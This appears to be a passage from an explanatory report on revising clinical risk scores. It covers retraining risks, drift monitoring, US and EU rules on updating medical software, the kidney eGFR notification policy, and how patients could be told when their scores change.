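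Retraining estimates the model's weights again and can add or remove inputs. It can improve the ranking of patients and correct errors that affect only some groups, but it needs far more data than a baseline correction. Fifty deaths are enough for a rough baseline correction, but for a model with 20 inputs they provide only 2.5 deaths per weight. A model retrained on a small local sample can easily be worse than the one it replaces. Even a model that is better overall may give some patients less accurate scores. A cutoff that suited the old version may also flag too many or too few people under the new one.

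Retraining is especially risky when people have acted on the score. Suppose a group of carriers has a 40% risk of cancer, all of them have surgery, and 2% still develop the disease. A model retrained on those outcomes, with no record of the surgery, would estimate the group's risk at 2%. The next carriers would decline surgery, about 40% of them would develop cancer, and another round of retraining would restore the high estimate. A baseline correction can fail in the same way. To avoid this, a developer needs treatment records and data from untreated people.

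Saelmans and colleagues reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that developers had updated only about 13% of them after their introduction.

### Monitoring for drift

A score drifts when its accuracy changes over time. The patients may change, the treatment may improve, or a hospital may buy a machine that measures something differently. A hospital can spot some of these changes quickly by checking every week whether the average patient is older than before, whether a laboratory value has gone missing, or whether the share of people with high scores has doubled. These checks can reveal a change, but not whether the predictions are still right.

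To find that out, the hospital has to compare predicted with observed outcomes over enough cases. If a score predicts E cases and is accurate, the observed number will usually fall within about 1.96 × √E of E. If the true number is 20% below the prediction, the shortfall of 0.2 × E exceeds that margin only when E is above about 96. With 96 predicted cases, the hospital still has only about a 50% chance of detecting the shortfall.

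A large hospital may see 96 cases of sepsis in a few months. It would take more than 50 years to find 96 advanced stomach cancers in a group of CDH1 carriers as large as the 2024 study's, even if no carrier had surgery. By then, the result would describe people who grew up two generations earlier.

Pooling data from many clinics shortens the wait. Developers can also monitor an earlier sign of the disease, but only if it reliably predicts the outcome that matters. The tiny lesions in CDH1 carriers' stomachs do not, since nearly every carrier has them. For diseases that take decades to appear, the best warning that a score is outdated will probably come from new research on people recruited in a different way, as it did for BRCA and CDH1. Someone has to be responsible for reading that research and deciding whether to change the score.

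The wait for outcomes cannot explain every delay in revising a score. Researchers could compare the kidney equation with directly measured kidney function at any time, yet the race term stayed in use from 1999 to 2021.

### The rules in December 2026

In the United States, a company normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The agency can instead approve future changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks a company to describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. If an update passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without another application. The guidance also covers labeling and the changes that still need a new submission (Brown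 and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

These plans make it easier to correct a score, but they are voluntary, and a company with a plan to retrain a model is not required to carry it out. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a gradual loss of calibration may never produce an event that anyone would recognize as reportable.

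European rules cover monitoring in more detail. Under the medical-device regulation of the European Union (2026), manufacturers must collect and analyze data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime and use them to update their assessment of its benefits and risks. Unlike the two research checklists, the regulation also takes irreversibility into account. Software falls into the strictest class if it informs decisions that could cause death or an irreversible decline in health, and into the next strictest if those decisions could lead to surgery.

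The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Providers must monitor performance after sale, and the systems must keep automatic logs. If a system continues to learn in use, its provider must limit the risk that biased outputs will distort its later inputs, the retraining problem described above.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Scores already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to leave old scores unchanged. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit duties that overlap with equally protective product rules. The European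 Commission (2025) has separately proposed revising the device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws, so the division of duties may change again.

| Rule | When it applies | Who hears about a problem or change |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on change plans | Current version from August 2025 | Users of the device, mainly through labeling |
| EU medical-device regulation | Since May 2021, later for some older devices | Authorities, and users through safety notices |
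| AI Act, listed uses such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 | Authorities and organizations using the system |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 | Authorities and organizations using the system |
| OPTN policy on kidney waiting time | Since January 2023, expanded in September 2025 | Every registered kidney candidate |

None of the general rules requires anyone to tell people scored by an earlier version that their score would now be different. The FDA can order a company to notify doctors and other people who should know, but only if a device poses an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. European safety notices go to the device's users, usually hospitals and doctors. For some listed uses, the AI Act will require organizations to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, but not to tell them if the score is later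 revised.

The kidney policy is the exception, though it covers only one equation. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) requires hospitals to tell every candidate whether they qualify for credit for extra waiting time, and to report the result of any application within 10 business days of receiving it. Hospitals had until September 11, 2026, to send these notices to people who had joined the list since January 4, 2024.

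Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, reports that four of the five network committees that commented on that backdated duty objected or raised concerns, fearing that it would take staff away from more urgent work. The exception was the committee representing patients. The committee responsible for the policy kept the duty because it thought patients' understanding of their own position mattered more than the paperwork, but it gave hospitals a year to comply and accepted proof of earlier notices. Keeping the duty seems right, since a patient who knows a hospital found no records can look for them herself.

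### What notice would require

The kidney correction was possible because the equation was public and simple. If an old report listed the result both with and without the race adjustment, a hospital could see whether the patient qualified. A machine-learned score might be harder to correct because it could depend on hundreds of entries in a health record that has since changed, and on a model version the company no longer keeps.

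Recalculating or even interpreting an old score requires a stored record of the score, its date, the model version and the inputs. The inputs must be copied when the score is calculated, because a later record may contain diagnoses that the model never used. If a new version needs information that nobody collected earlier, the notice can only offer a new assessment. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose. Six months is plainly too short for a lifetime cancer risk. Keeping health data for decades creates a privacy risk, so clinics would have to restrict access and tell patients what they store.

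A notice policy must also define a material change. A revision matters when it could move someone across her risk threshold, so a fixed number of percentage points works poorly as the definition.

Suppose a revision halves everyone's odds. At a threshold of 20%, the revision changes the decision only for people with old scores between 20% and 33%. Thresholds differ between patients, so a clinic might allow for any threshold from 10% to 40% and contact people with old scores between 10% and 57%. It should first contact those who have not yet acted. It should also wait until it is confident in the revision, or it could advise people near a threshold to change their decision and later have to withdraw that advice.

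When a risk score is revised, the developer usually doesn't know who the patients are, and the clinic that does may not hear about the change. As with reclassified variants, sharing responsibility for telling patients can leave each party waiting for another to act. In the kidney case, the network wrote the rule and supplied a list of Black candidates, and each hospital had to search the records, apply for the correction and notify the patients. For risk scores, a sensible rule would require the developer to tell every clinic which scores have changed materially, and the clinic to contact the people affected. A public registry could take over when a company or clinic closes.

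The letter can be short. A sample from the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2023) tells the patient that her recorded race may make her eligible, describes the laboratory report she needs, and says the hospital will work with her other clinics to find it. A notice about a cancer score should also give the old and new estimates, the reason for the change, and what she can still do.

### Frequent updates and fixed versions

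The argument for frequent updates is that every delay leads to more decisions based on a known error. If someone had corrected EuroSCORE's baseline each year, fewer patients would have seen greatly exaggerated estimates of their risk of death. Doctors may also find small, regular corrections easier to adjust to than a sudden fall in an estimate from 70% to 10%.

A validation study tests one version of a model, so a model that changes every month may never keep the same version long enough to be tested against outcomes that are slow to appear. Two similar patients could also receive different scores because one came to the clinic a week later, and investigators might be unable to work out what either was told. Some updates would reflect only chance variation, as the 2026 change in the estimated ovarian cancer risk for BRCA1 carriers aged 75 may have done.

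For irreversible decisions, fixed versions with scheduled reviews are the safer choice. The developer can study new data continuously but release a new version only after testing it, with a faster process for correcting serious errors. Between releases, everyone uses the same numbered version, and the clinic records which one. Months can pass between a score and an operation, so the clinic should also check for a newer version shortly before surgery and recalculate the patient's risk if there is one.
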